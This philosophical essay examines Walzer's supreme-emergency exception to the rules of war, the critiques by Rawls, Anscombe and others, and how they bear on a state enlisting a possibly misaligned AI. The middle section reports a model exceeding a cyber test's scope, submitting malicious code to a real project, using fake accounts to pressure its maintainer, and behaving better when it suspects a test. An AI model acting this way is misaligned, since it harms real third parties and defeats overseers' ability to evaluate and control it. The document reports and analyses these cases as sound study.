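# Supreme emergency, the lesser evil and the use of a possibly misaligned AI

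## The rules of war and the choice under discussion

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is an imminent danger to a community that is unusual and horrifying in kind. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that such a danger can override the rules of war, including the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The standard example is the prospect of a Nazi victory in Europe. Other philosophers reject the exception outright, or accept it only as a tragedy or as the lesser of two evils. Their dispute bears on the newer question of whether a state or faction facing destruction may accept decisive help from an artificial intelligence that it suspects of having goals of its own. Walzer and his critics were writing about acts such as the bombing of cities, so applying their arguments to AI means drawing conclusions they did not draw themselves.

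### When a state may fight, and how

The exception belongs to just-war theory, which *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) places between two simpler positions. Realists deny that morality applies in war. Pacifists think that morality always applies and could never permit what war involves. Just-war theorists want to justify some wars and to limit how anyone fights them.

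The theory has two parts. The first, *jus ad bellum*, concerns the decision to go to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, also by Lazar, gives the usual conditions. The war must have a just cause, which traditionally means defending one's own state or an ally, or stopping atrocities on a huge scale. A body with legitimate authority must wage it, and that cause must be the real aim rather than a pretext. The war must also have a reasonable prospect of success, achieve good that outweighs the harm it does (proportionality), and be a last resort.

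War can meet the last-resort condition even when other options might work. Some other option nearly always has some chance of working, and the options include the various ways of submitting to the enemy. If diplomacy would do less harm than war but is less likely to succeed, a government has to ask whether the reduction in harm is large enough to oblige it to accept the lower chance of success. If not, war already counts as the last resort.

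*Jus in bello* covers conduct during war. Its central rule, noncombatant immunity, forbids ever deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. Soldiers may cause civilian deaths as a side effect of striking a military target only if the deaths are proportionate to the strike's aim and no less harmful means would achieve it.

Walzer defends the distinction between soldiers and civilians by appealing to rights. He argues that everyone starts with a right to life and loses its protection only through some act of his own, such as joining an army and becoming dangerous to others. Civilians have done no such thing. Philosophers call a person liable to be killed when killing him would not wrong him. Critics known as revisionists object that soldiers who fight for a just cause have done nothing to forfeit their rights, while many civilians contribute to unjust wars through their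 work, taxes and votes.

The two camps agree that a right can be overridden even though the person still holds it, and this matters more for the exception than their disagreement does. If the good at stake is very great, it may be permissible to kill someone who is not liable to be killed. The killer then infringes the victim's right and wrongs him, but does not act wrongly all things considered. Supreme emergency is the name for the wartime cases in which Walzer thinks this can be true of killing civilians.

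Lazar doubts that the traditional conditions work as a checklist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a war might fail most of them and still be permissible because every alternative is worse. On his account, only proportionality and necessity are strictly required, and last resort is necessity applied to the war as a whole. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with all the other ways of meeting the threat. If an attacker is about to kill someone, killing him would be proportionate. But if a blow to the head would stop him, killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

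Governments have to make these comparisons before they know the outcomes. The obvious remedy is to compare expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of killing a thousand people has an expected harm of a hundred deaths, the same as a plan certain to kill a hundred. Lazar adds that this simple method obscures important questions that philosophers have not worked out. Most non-consequentialists also give more weight to harm that an agent intends than to harm the agent merely foresees.

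### Intended and foreseen harm

That last distinction is the basis of the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The standard example compares two bomber crews. One bombs a town to kill civilians and so break the enemy's morale, while the other bombs a munitions works knowing that the blast will kill the people who live nearby. Even if the death tolls are identical, the doctrine forbids the first bombing and may permit the second, because only the first crew needs the deaths for its plan to work.

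A traditional formulation of the doctrine of double effect sets four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself. The agent must intend only the good effect, and the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. There must also be a reason grave enough to allow the harm. Because of this fourth condition, which people often forget, a harm is not justified merely because it was foreseen but not intended. A doctor may give a dying patient a dose of morphine that might shorten his life, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose, even if he intends only to relieve the pain. Walzer adds that those who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even when that means taking more risk themselves or giving up part of what they hoped to gain.

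Some critics of the distinction are not consequentialists. Some point out that a harm can be so closely tied to the chosen means that calling it a side effect looks like wordplay. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe also suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If so, the moral verdict may be shaping the judgment about intention that was supposed to support it.

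### Three views of forbidden acts

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. On this view no kind of act is wrong in itself, so a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs would need some reason beyond the nature of the act not to do it. Deontologists hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would make the world go better. Just-war theory is deontological, even though it weighs harms. As Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) points out, under the theory a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong because it lacks a just cause.

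Deontologists disagree about whether preventing a catastrophe can justify an act that is normally forbidden. Absolutists hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, and Kant endorsed the Latin motto for this view, "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, by Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, tests absolutism with a case in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Absolutists still forbid the torture, and many readers think this refutes absolutism.

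Threshold deontology, the main alternative, holds that the prohibition applies until the harm of keeping it becomes great enough. Torturing one innocent person to save two others would still be wrong, but torturing him to save a thousand might not be, depending on where the threshold lies. The hardest part of the theory is saying where the threshold lies and why it lies there.

These positions are easiest to state when the agent knows what his act will do. Alexander and Moore note that deontologists have only recently begun to ask what a prohibition implies when he does not know. In their example, a mining company wants to set off dynamite, and the blast might knock a man into the path of a runaway trolley, where his body would stop it and save five people further down the track. Many deontologists would forbid pushing him. It is much less clear whether the same principle forbids taking a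 small risk of using him this way, and deontologists have not agreed on an answer.

### Justification and excuse

A person accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification, arguing that he was permitted to do what he did, or an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but arguing that others should not fully blame him for it. Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, reports near-consensus among English-speaking theorists of criminal law on roughly this division, but argues that it is the wrong one for lawyers. On his view, a justified act is not a crime under criminal law, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime for which the state may not punish him. His objection concerns the law, so the moral distinction still stands.

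Duress shows how an excuse works. A gunman threatens to shoot a homeowner unless the homeowner shoots a third person. If the homeowner obeys, he has no justification, because the victim's right to life outweighs the homeowner's reason to save himself. But he has an excuse, because we do not expect more of someone in that position.

Someone who harms an innocent bystander because nothing else will prevent a much greater harm to others has what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. The bystander has grounds for complaint, unlike an attacker whose victim uses necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* sets out the common view that the bystander's right is overridden but remains in force, so the person who harms him is justified but still wrongs him.

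A government that has yet to act can look for a justification and be guided by what it finds. An excuse is no help in deciding what to do, because it affects only how much blame the government deserves afterwards.

### Why a developer may suspect an AI and be unable to settle the matter

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". Developers train a modern system rather than writing out its goals line by line, so they have to infer those goals, largely from what the system does.

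An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the inference can be. AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, could hack by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

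Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, on grounds that did not support the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real. The behaviour is evidence that the model does not reliably keep to its limits. It leaves open whether the model also has a settled aim that its makers would reject, because bad reasoning in pursuit of the assigned task could produce much the same record.

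Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, because models increasingly recognise tests. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but so large a drop raises the concern that good test results may partly reflect models' awareness that they are being tested.

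Anthropic measures this tendency with tools that read a model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, but objects that the company gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 during the investigation of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

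Specialists also disagree about how much staged temptations can reveal, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 study based partly on 25 expert interviews. The summary also judges that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. By December, AISI's position in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. An evaluator can therefore have good reason to suspect a system but no test that would confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

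### The working case

In this invented case, a state is losing a war that it did not start. Its government expects the enemy to destroy the state within months, and well-informed outsiders agree. An advanced AI developed inside the state offers a plan that the general staff believes would probably reverse the war. The state's evaluators suspect that the AI has hidden goals, because it behaves noticeably better when it has reason to think it is being watched, and because its assigned work doesn't seem to explain some of its internal states. They can't prove that the goals exist or rule them out, and the war will be over before they could finish another round of tests.

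Enlisting an AI means relying on it for decisive help against a rival and giving it the access and power this requires. Here the state would have to hand over:

- access to military networks, including intelligence feeds and the systems that direct weapons;
- data centres and electricity, with permission to run as many copies of itself as the plan needs;
- authority to act without a person approving each step, because the plan depends on being faster than the rival;
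- freedom to operate on the open internet and inside the rival's systems, where the state's monitors cannot follow it;
- release from the safeguards its developer built in, such as those against hacking;
- a say over factories, money and personnel;
- in practice, the off switch, since once the defence runs through the AI, shutting it down means losing the war.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes, the greater the potential harm if it acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions. In this case, the people exposed to that harm include the state's own citizens, the rival's civilians, and people in countries that have no part in the war. Nobody in the government wants the AI to hurt these people, but the government foresees that it might.

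The alternatives are to fight on without the AI, look for another ally, negotiate, or surrender. The case leaves open whether "destroy" means massacre or the end of the state's independence, and whether the government could take back what it had handed over. The case could also involve a faction within a state instead of a government, or a race to build the stronger AI instead of a war. The evaluators disagree about how likely the hidden goals are, and none of them can say what the AI would do to achieve them.

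## The case for an exception when a community faces destruction

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it early in the Second World War as the minister responsible for the Royal Navy. German industry depended on Swedish iron ore. In winter, when the Baltic froze, trains carried the ore to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships brought it down the coast inside Norway's neutral waters, where the British navy could not lawfully stop them. Churchill wanted to mine those waters to force the ships out into the Atlantic. He told the Cabinet that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, so they should not tie its hands, and that in a supreme emergency the letter of the law should not obstruct those defending it.

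In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer finds two arguments in this memorandum and accepts only one. He rejects what he calls the sliding scale, the idea that a side with a better cause has more rights in battle. Britain's cause, however just, did not reduce the rights of the Norwegians, who had attacked nobody and whose lives the plan put at risk. The argument he accepts is that the Norwegians kept those rights, but Britain could override them if enough was at stake.

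Anyone who pleads necessity has to show both that the act is necessary for victory and that victory is morally necessary. In 1914 Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pleaded necessity for invading neutral Belgium. Walzer thinks Bethmann Hollweg could show neither, since Germany had other ways to defend its territory and was not fighting for its survival. Churchill could show that defeating Nazism was morally necessary, but not that mining Norwegian waters was necessary to do it. When Britain laid the mines in April 1940, the day before Germany invaded Norway, the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the Cabinet was hoping for a quick victory. The real emergency came that summer, after the defeat of France, and Churchill had not foreseen it.

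### Imminence and the nature of the danger

Walzer draws two criteria from these thoughts and requires both. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

Imminence is the easiest criterion for governments to claim. Stanley Baldwin, a British prime minister between the wars, said in 1932 that no treaty would prevent the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that individuals do not always strike at innocent people to save themselves, and that we often say they have a duty to accept the risk, even the risk of death. He adds that every losing government has its back to the wall, whether defeat would bring a small loss of territory, a heavy indemnity, some embarrassment for its leaders or the murder of millions. If approaching defeat were enough to justify attacking civilians, the rules of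 war would protect them only from the winning side.

For Walzer, a horrifying enemy does not by itself justify attacking innocent people. Nazism was as evil in the winter of 1939 as it was a year later, but in 1939 Britain still had other ways to fight. A government that attacks innocent people while it has alternatives does so to win faster or to reduce its own risks, and Walzer accepts neither reason, however just the war.

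Walzer uses Nazism as his standard for how terrible the threat must be, because it threatened everything decent and its victory would have had consequences beyond calculation. He is suspicious of most other claims, since governments at war routinely describe their enemies this way, and he wants to know whether a detached observer would agree. Benbaji points out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Walzer's argument rests on the regime the Nazis would have set up after winning, not on their attacks on civilians. The argument would therefore have permitted the bombing of German cities even if Germany had kept strictly to the rules of war.

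Walzer is less clear about threats that fall short of Nazism. He lists the loss of national independence among the possible consequences of defeat, but he does not say whether that alone would qualify as a supreme emergency. He writes of a world in which whole peoples are "enslaved or massacred", which suggests that it would not. Yet he also counts the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values of international society. Walzer never considered anything like the working case, but on his criteria the government would have a much stronger claim if it faced a massacre than if it faced only the loss of independence.

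### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's one clear example of a supreme emergency is Britain's position between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. In June 1940 a directive still required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews received orders to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, and working-class districts became the main targets. By Walzer's figures, the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

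Many British officers wanted to keep aiming at military targets and to treat civilian deaths as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect would allow, but their aircraft could not bomb accurately enough. They could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two-thirds of them attacked their target. Only a third of those, or little more than a fifth of the whole force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest to describe such a raid as an attack on a factory that happened to destroy the houses around it, since the houses would most likely burn and the factory survive. Britain could either bomb cities or, as the rules of war required, do without a bombing offensive until something changed.

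Some of the reasons given for not waiting were poor. Churchill presented the raids as repayment for the German bombing of London and claimed that Londoners overwhelmingly wanted such raids. In a 1941 opinion poll, about three-quarters of people in rural northern counties that had barely been bombed favoured reprisal raids, compared with 45% in central London. Walzer dismisses revenge as a justification and turns to the military argument.

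Bomber Command was the only British force that could hurt Germany, and in September 1940 Churchill said that the bombers alone offered the means of victory. Walzer thinks nobody had a right to that much confidence. He therefore supposes only that Germany's eventual defeat would have been far less likely without the bombing of cities. A leader who orders the bombing then wagers a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph. He commits the crime without knowing whether it will prevent the evil.

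Walzer allows the wager only if there is no other way of avoiding the evil, nor even a reasonable chance of one. The leader must also have studied the case as closely as he could, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and his fear must be neither hysterical nor self-serving. Under these conditions, Walzer thinks the leader must wager, though he may still be mistaken. Even if his side wins, the leader may never learn whether the killing contributed to the victory.

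Walzer declines to put numbers on these probabilities and offers no method for estimating them. He says only that the bombing became easier to justify as a German victory without it became more certain, and he doubts that different probabilities would change the moral argument unless they were very different. This leaves a large gap in the doctrine, because a government that knows it will commit a crime needs some idea of how much the crime must improve its chances. He also reports that many experts believe the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries, and there was pressure at the time to use them to support ground forces instead. His verdict therefore depends on what British leaders could reasonably believe in 1940 and 1941, when they saw no other way to take the offensive.

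Enlisting a suspect AI would be a different kind of wager, which Walzer does not discuss. The government in the working case would impose a risk of unknown size, partly on people outside the war, to try to prevent the destruction of its own community. Its choice looks easier to defend than the bombing because it would not be setting out to kill civilians and no crime would be certain. But unlike Walzer's leader, it would not know what it was going to do to its victims.

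Walzer also refuses to make the bombing easier to accept by thinking less of the people it killed. Many in Britain took comfort in knowing that the victims were German and some were Nazis. Walzer asks how they would have felt about a plan that required the deliberate slaughter of civilians in occupied France. Most would have found it much harder to support, even though French and German civilians have the same protection against deliberate attack. Bomber crews could not pick out the Germans who shared responsibility for Nazism. Walzer writes that if Britain had to bomb cities, it was best to acknowledge that it was killing the innocent.

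The bombing continued well after its justification had ended. In July 1942 Churchill himself observed that the idea of winning by bombing dated from when Britain was fighting alone, and that Russian damage to the German army and the arrival of American forces had opened other possibilities. Walzer thinks the bombing should have stopped then. Churchill continued it, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the emergency had passed, including those killed at Dresden in 1945, when the war was nearly won.

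Defenders of these later raids argued that they would shorten the war and save more lives than they took. Walzer thinks this would not justify the raids even if it were true. He imagines killing 278,966 civilians, a number he made up, to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths, and calls such an act "godlike" and horrendous. In ordinary war, civilians' rights are meant to rule out this kind of calculation.

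### Why the survival of a community is different

If saving a larger number of lives cannot justify the bombing, Walzer has to explain why saving a community can. This is harder because he does not allow an individual to kill a bystander to save his own life. States seem to have a wider licence, and Walzer admits he isn't sure he can explain why without treating communal life as transcendent, which he does not believe it is.

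Walzer considers whether the case for an exception is only "a matter of arithmetic", so that a nation may violate the rights of a smaller number of people to save its own larger population. But then a nation of eighty million could kill far more civilians in its own defence than a nation of four million, and he very much doubts that large and small nations have different entitlements. He proposes instead that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred would be "literally unbearable". He ranks the survival and freedom of political communities so highly because their members share a way of life that they received from their ancestors and expect to hand on to their children.

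It also explains why Walzer is inclined to say, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to a single nation could also create a supreme emergency. Churchill did not have to face this question, because Nazism threatened all of Europe. Part of Walzer's reason is that political leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but have no right to sacrifice their fellow citizens.

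Walzer developed the point in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", included in *Arguing About War* (2004). There he defines a supreme emergency as imminent danger to "our deepest values and our collective survival". He calls the doctrine communitarian because it rests on the value of the community as well as the value of its individual members. A state can replace its government, but nobody can replace a political community without eliminating its people or forcing them to live in another way. Those who lose their community face "moral as well as physical extinction". Walzer writes that in such danger the usual constraints no longer bind and "a certain kind of utilitarianism reimposes itself". A government may then do what is militarily necessary, provided that it does not cause an even greater disaster. The rights of its victims remain in force, so leaders who override them do what they must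 and are still guilty, a condition philosophers call dirty hands.

Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, questions how utilitarianism can reimpose itself. Walzer's explanation is that we cannot help giving overwhelming weight to such a disaster. Sandin suspects that Walzer is relying on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so leaders who cannot ignore the consequences have no duty to ignore them. But whether people are overwhelmed in this way is a question for psychology, and Sandin doubts that everyone would be. Walzer's earlier book gives Sandin some support. In it, Walzer says he cannot know that leaders will inevitably override the rules. He also uses the same principle against Baldwin, arguing that because people can accept death rather than kill the innocent, we can demand it of them.

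Sandin describes another way to set the threshold, a version of threshold deontology that the American philosopher Christopher Toner calls institutional. It allows an agent to set a prohibition aside when keeping it would do damage "that would tend towards the destruction of the institution of morality itself". Toner thinks this is probably the best way to understand Walzer's doctrine, and Sandin finds the interpretation reasonable. The interpretation explains why no particular number of deaths marks the threshold. An earthquake that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could go on living by moral rules, whereas a Nazi empire would have trained its subjects to live without them.

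The institutional reading fits Walzer less well when only one community is in danger. If a small nation disappeared, the rest of the world would keep its moral rules, so the nation's destruction would cross the threshold only if each community's values are in some sense a morality of their own. Sandin notes that Walzer's communitarianism suggests this. The institutional reading also implies that the prohibition on killing civilians lapses for a time to protect morality as a whole, whereas Walzer holds that it never lapses, and that leaders override it and carry the guilt.

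Toner (2005) opposes the exception in *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, arguing that anyone who grants it to political communities must also grant it to individuals, who could then kill innocent people in their own supreme emergencies. He regards this as a serious problem for the doctrine, though he does not claim that it refutes every argument for an exception. Walzer is least sure of himself on this point. The argument about leaders partly answers Toner, because a person can choose to die for a principle but a prime minister cannot make that choice for a whole population. However, parents and others also have people in their care whom they may not sacrifice.

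### Hiroshima and the threats a government makes for itself

Defenders of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 also pleaded necessity, and Walzer states their argument as strongly as he can. Japan had lost the war but refused the unconditional surrender that the United States demanded. It had more than two million soldiers ready to resist an invasion. The Americans had just suffered almost 80,000 casualties in the battle for Okinawa, where nearly the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 died. President Truman's advisers expected as many as a million more American casualties if the war went on, with far higher Japanese losses. Meanwhile the Americans were burning Japanese cities with incendiary bombs, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed an estimated 100,000 people. An atomic bomb might end all of this. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought that nobody in his position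 with such a weapon could have failed to use it.

Walzer accepts that the deaths of several million people would be a great evil, and that extreme measures might be warranted to prevent it. But he objects to the American argument for dropping the atomic bomb in 1945, because the Americans were themselves threatening the slaughter they proposed to prevent, and had already begun it. They were saying that unless they dropped the bomb, they would go on burning cities and then invade. In 1940, by contrast, the British could say that unless they bombed German cities, the Nazis would win and enslave or murder their opponents.

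The expected casualties followed from the United States' demand for unconditional surrender, and it could have prevented them by asking for less. Walzer thinks it should never have made that demand of Japan, whose rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion". Justice required defeating them but not overthrowing their government. The Americans therefore owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation", and Walzer calls it a double crime to have used the bomb without attempting one. By this reasoning, a threat that follows from a government's own war aims is not a supreme emergency, because the government can remove it by changing those aims.

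Walzer returned to the subject in *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), a symposium in the American magazine *Dissent*. He considers a newer argument, that the horror of the two atomic bombings might be the reason no state had used a nuclear weapon since. Walzer grants that this may be true. If so, he says, Truman had moral luck, meaning that events he did not control made his act look better than it was. But he doubts that Americans should find the argument comforting. Those who make it must think that the United States would otherwise have used the bomb in Korea or Vietnam, when nobody was threatening its own territory or people. One unjustified use would then have prevented another by the same country, so the danger would again have been of America's own making.

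### Rawls's version

The American political philosopher John Rawls accepted the exception and wrote that his account of just war did not differ from Walzer's in any significant respect. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that reasoning about costs and benefits must stay within the rules of war except in a supreme emergency. But he justified the exception on different grounds, which change who may invoke it.

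Rawls gives two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win. Nazism threatened incalculable moral and political evil "for civilized life everywhere", and the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake. Such a threat justifies the exception on behalf of what Rawls calls well-ordered societies, which are either liberal democracies or "decent" societies. Decent societies are not democratic, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult their members through representative bodies. Rawls also recognises benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions. He allows them to defend themselves against attack, but he does not count them as well-ordered or mention them when he sets out the exception.

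Walzer begins with the endangered community, whereas neither of Rawls's reasons refers to Britain's survival as such. It is therefore unclear whether Rawls would have permitted a single well-ordered state to attack civilians if its destruction posed no wider threat. Walzer's doctrine probably permits this. A repressive state that was a victim of aggression and whose people faced massacre would also have a claim under Walzer's doctrine, but would struggle to make one under Rawls's.

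Rawls also asks for more certainty than Walzer. In his essay in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, he said plainly that Britain could properly have bombed Hamburg and Berlin while it stood alone. Four years later he said only that it "possibly" could have, and only if it was sure that the bombing would do some substantial good rather than bring a doubtful marginal gain. Walzer speaks of a wager because his leader can never be sure. Britain would have struggled to meet Rawls's condition in 1941, when few of its aircraft could hit even a large target. Rawls wrote the condition for direct attacks on civilians, but if it also governed enlisting an AI, a plan that would only probably reverse the war might not meet it either.

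The two men nearly agree on the dates. For Rawls, the emergency began with the fall of France in June 1940 and lasted at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941. He concedes that it could extend to the summer and autumn of 1942, or even to the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. He holds that the bombing of Dresden clearly came too late and that the exception was never available to the United States against Japan. He adds that even while the exception applies, other prohibitions remain, including the one on torturing prisoners of war.

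In his 1995 essay, Rawls suggests that in some circumstances a democratic people might do better to accept defeat, if the enemy's terms are moderate and not humiliating and a decent political relationship is possible afterwards. Hitler ruled this out, because he accepted no relationship with his enemies except domination by force. Walzer's chapter does not develop Rawls's idea, but his Hiroshima test similarly requires the winning side to consider what it could stop demanding. By Rawls's reasoning, the losing side has to find out what surrender would actually mean before it claims that it has no choice.

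Rawls denies that the exception involves a balancing of interests. He says leaders have to judge whether certain objective circumstances are present, though he admits that the concept is vague and that judgments will sometimes differ. This answers the charge that he is adding up lives, but not the charge that the exception conflicts with his own theory of justice, which builds on Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as a means to someone else's ends. Medina argues in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that deliberately killing innocent noncombatants treats them merely as a means, and that an appeal to supreme emergency cannot remove the conflict.

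### Whether the doctrine is consistent

Critics have made a similar complaint against Walzer. They say he rejects utilitarianism but judges by consequences in an emergency, and rejects realism but quotes with apparent approval the maxim that necessity knows no rules. He also condemns terrorism by non-state groups, yet permits a state to kill civilians to break an enemy's morale. Benbaji notes that, even on the argument for the exception, statesmen who use it violate their victims' rights, just as terrorists do.

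Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) defends Walzer against all three charges. Lund finds the doctrine morally troubling but "tightly cabined", and argues that it is consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Walzer is a pluralist about the foundations of ethics, so he never set out to derive every judgment from a single principle. He has always valued political community highly, and he doubts that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions.

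Walzer's own judgments support the claim that the doctrine is narrow. He accepts the plea of necessity for bombing German cities before mid-1942, and rejects it for the later bombing of those cities, the invasion of Belgium, the mining of Norwegian waters, and the bombing of Hiroshima. But he also describes nuclear deterrence as a response to a supreme emergency that has become permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rare exception.

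The charge about utilitarianism is the easiest to answer. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's position too vague as it stands, but not inconsistent on this point. A person can reject the utilitarian claim that only consequences count and still give consequences some weight, as just-war theorists do in the rule of proportionality. Primoratz adds that the conditions for going to war and the rules for fighting it can be logically separate and equally important in normal times, even if the need to win a just war overrides a rule of fighting in an extreme case. A critic who rules this out assumes without argument that the rules for fighting are absolute.

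The comparison with terrorism is harder to answer. If the survival of a political community can justify killing civilians, a stateless people facing extermination seems to have as good a claim as a state. Walzer has no obvious reason to reject that claim, since he emphasizes community and a people can share a way of life without having a government. The two criteria would still exclude most terrorist groups and most states, because they rarely face imminent massacre and usually have other ways to fight.

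Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, suggests that some of the trouble comes from reading Walzer as proposing a change to the laws of war. On his interpretation, Walzer is thinking aloud, responsibly, about what happens and what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable no longer hold. On this reading, the law would contain no exception for supreme emergencies, and a leader who bombed a city in one would still be breaking it.

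## The case against any exception

On Waldron's reading, a leader who bombed a city in a supreme emergency would be breaking the law but might still be doing the right thing. Absolutists deny that the bombing could be right. They hold that a government must accept defeat if it cannot save its community without deliberately killing civilians.

### Truman's degree

In 1956 the University of Oxford decided to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught there, opposed it, lost the vote, and explained her reasons in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956). She conceded that an honorary degree usually rewards people only for being distinguished, so nobody need ask whether they deserve it. But Truman was known worldwide for ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and she thought that people who praise or flatter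 someone for a bad action can share in its guilt.

Anscombe's argument rests on the principle that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She counted people as innocent if they were neither fighting nor supplying others with the means to fight, whether or not they were blameless. A farmer is innocent even if soldiers may eat his wheat. A conscript under arms is not innocent, even when he is asleep, but he becomes innocent when he surrenders. British propagandists had claimed that a modern nation fights as a whole, so that anyone who bought a postage stamp was contributing to the war effort. Anscombe replied that some cases are clear even when the line is hard to draw, and that Hiroshima was one of them.

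Anscombe's account of why states may kill suggests why no emergency could lift the prohibition on killing the innocent. She argues that laws are useless without force, and that the police sometimes cannot stop rioters or gangsters without fighting them. The same need entitles a state to order its people to fight foreign attackers. On this account, the state may kill only convicted criminals and people who are doing something that has to be stopped. She calls the lives of the innocent "the actual point of society". She does not discuss supreme emergencies, but it seems to follow that an emergency makes victory more urgent without giving the government any new authority to kill people who are harming nobody.

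The prohibition also does not depend on an agreement between the two sides. In 1939 Britain assured President Roosevelt that it would not attack civilians, with a reservation that Anscombe paraphrases as "If the Germans do it we shall do it too." She thinks this attitude makes sense for the rules of boxing, which nobody promises to keep once his opponent has abandoned them, but not for murder.

She also had religious grounds. In a passage from "War and Murder" (1961), reproduced in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she appeals to the Jewish and Christian teaching that divine law forbids shedding innocent blood. People who do not share her faith can accept her argument about the state's authority, but they may find it harder to see why the prohibition should hold whatever the consequences.

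### Letting the heavens fall

Anscombe reports that people asked her whether she would refuse to boil one baby if that would save a thousand people, or a million, from some frightful disaster. She grants that, given the conditions, the atomic bombs probably saved a huge number of lives by averting an invasion of Japan. But she replies, as Walzer did two decades later, that the Allies had created those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender. They held to that demand even after Stalin told them that Japan had twice asked him to mediate.

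This reply works for Hiroshima but not for every case. Britain had not created the danger it faced in 1940 and could not have removed it by demanding less. Anscombe's principle forbids bombing cities even in that case, so an absolutist has to admit that a community might be destroyed when a crime could have saved it.

The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend calls this the "let justice be done though the heavens fall" position. He objects that it is unrealistic, because leaders facing a massacre will not accept such limits on how they fight, and irresponsible, because a government's foremost duty is to protect its citizens from massacre and enslavement. Sidney Axinn, who writes on military ethics, adds that nobody wants leaders so worried about their own morality that they will not do what is necessary to win.

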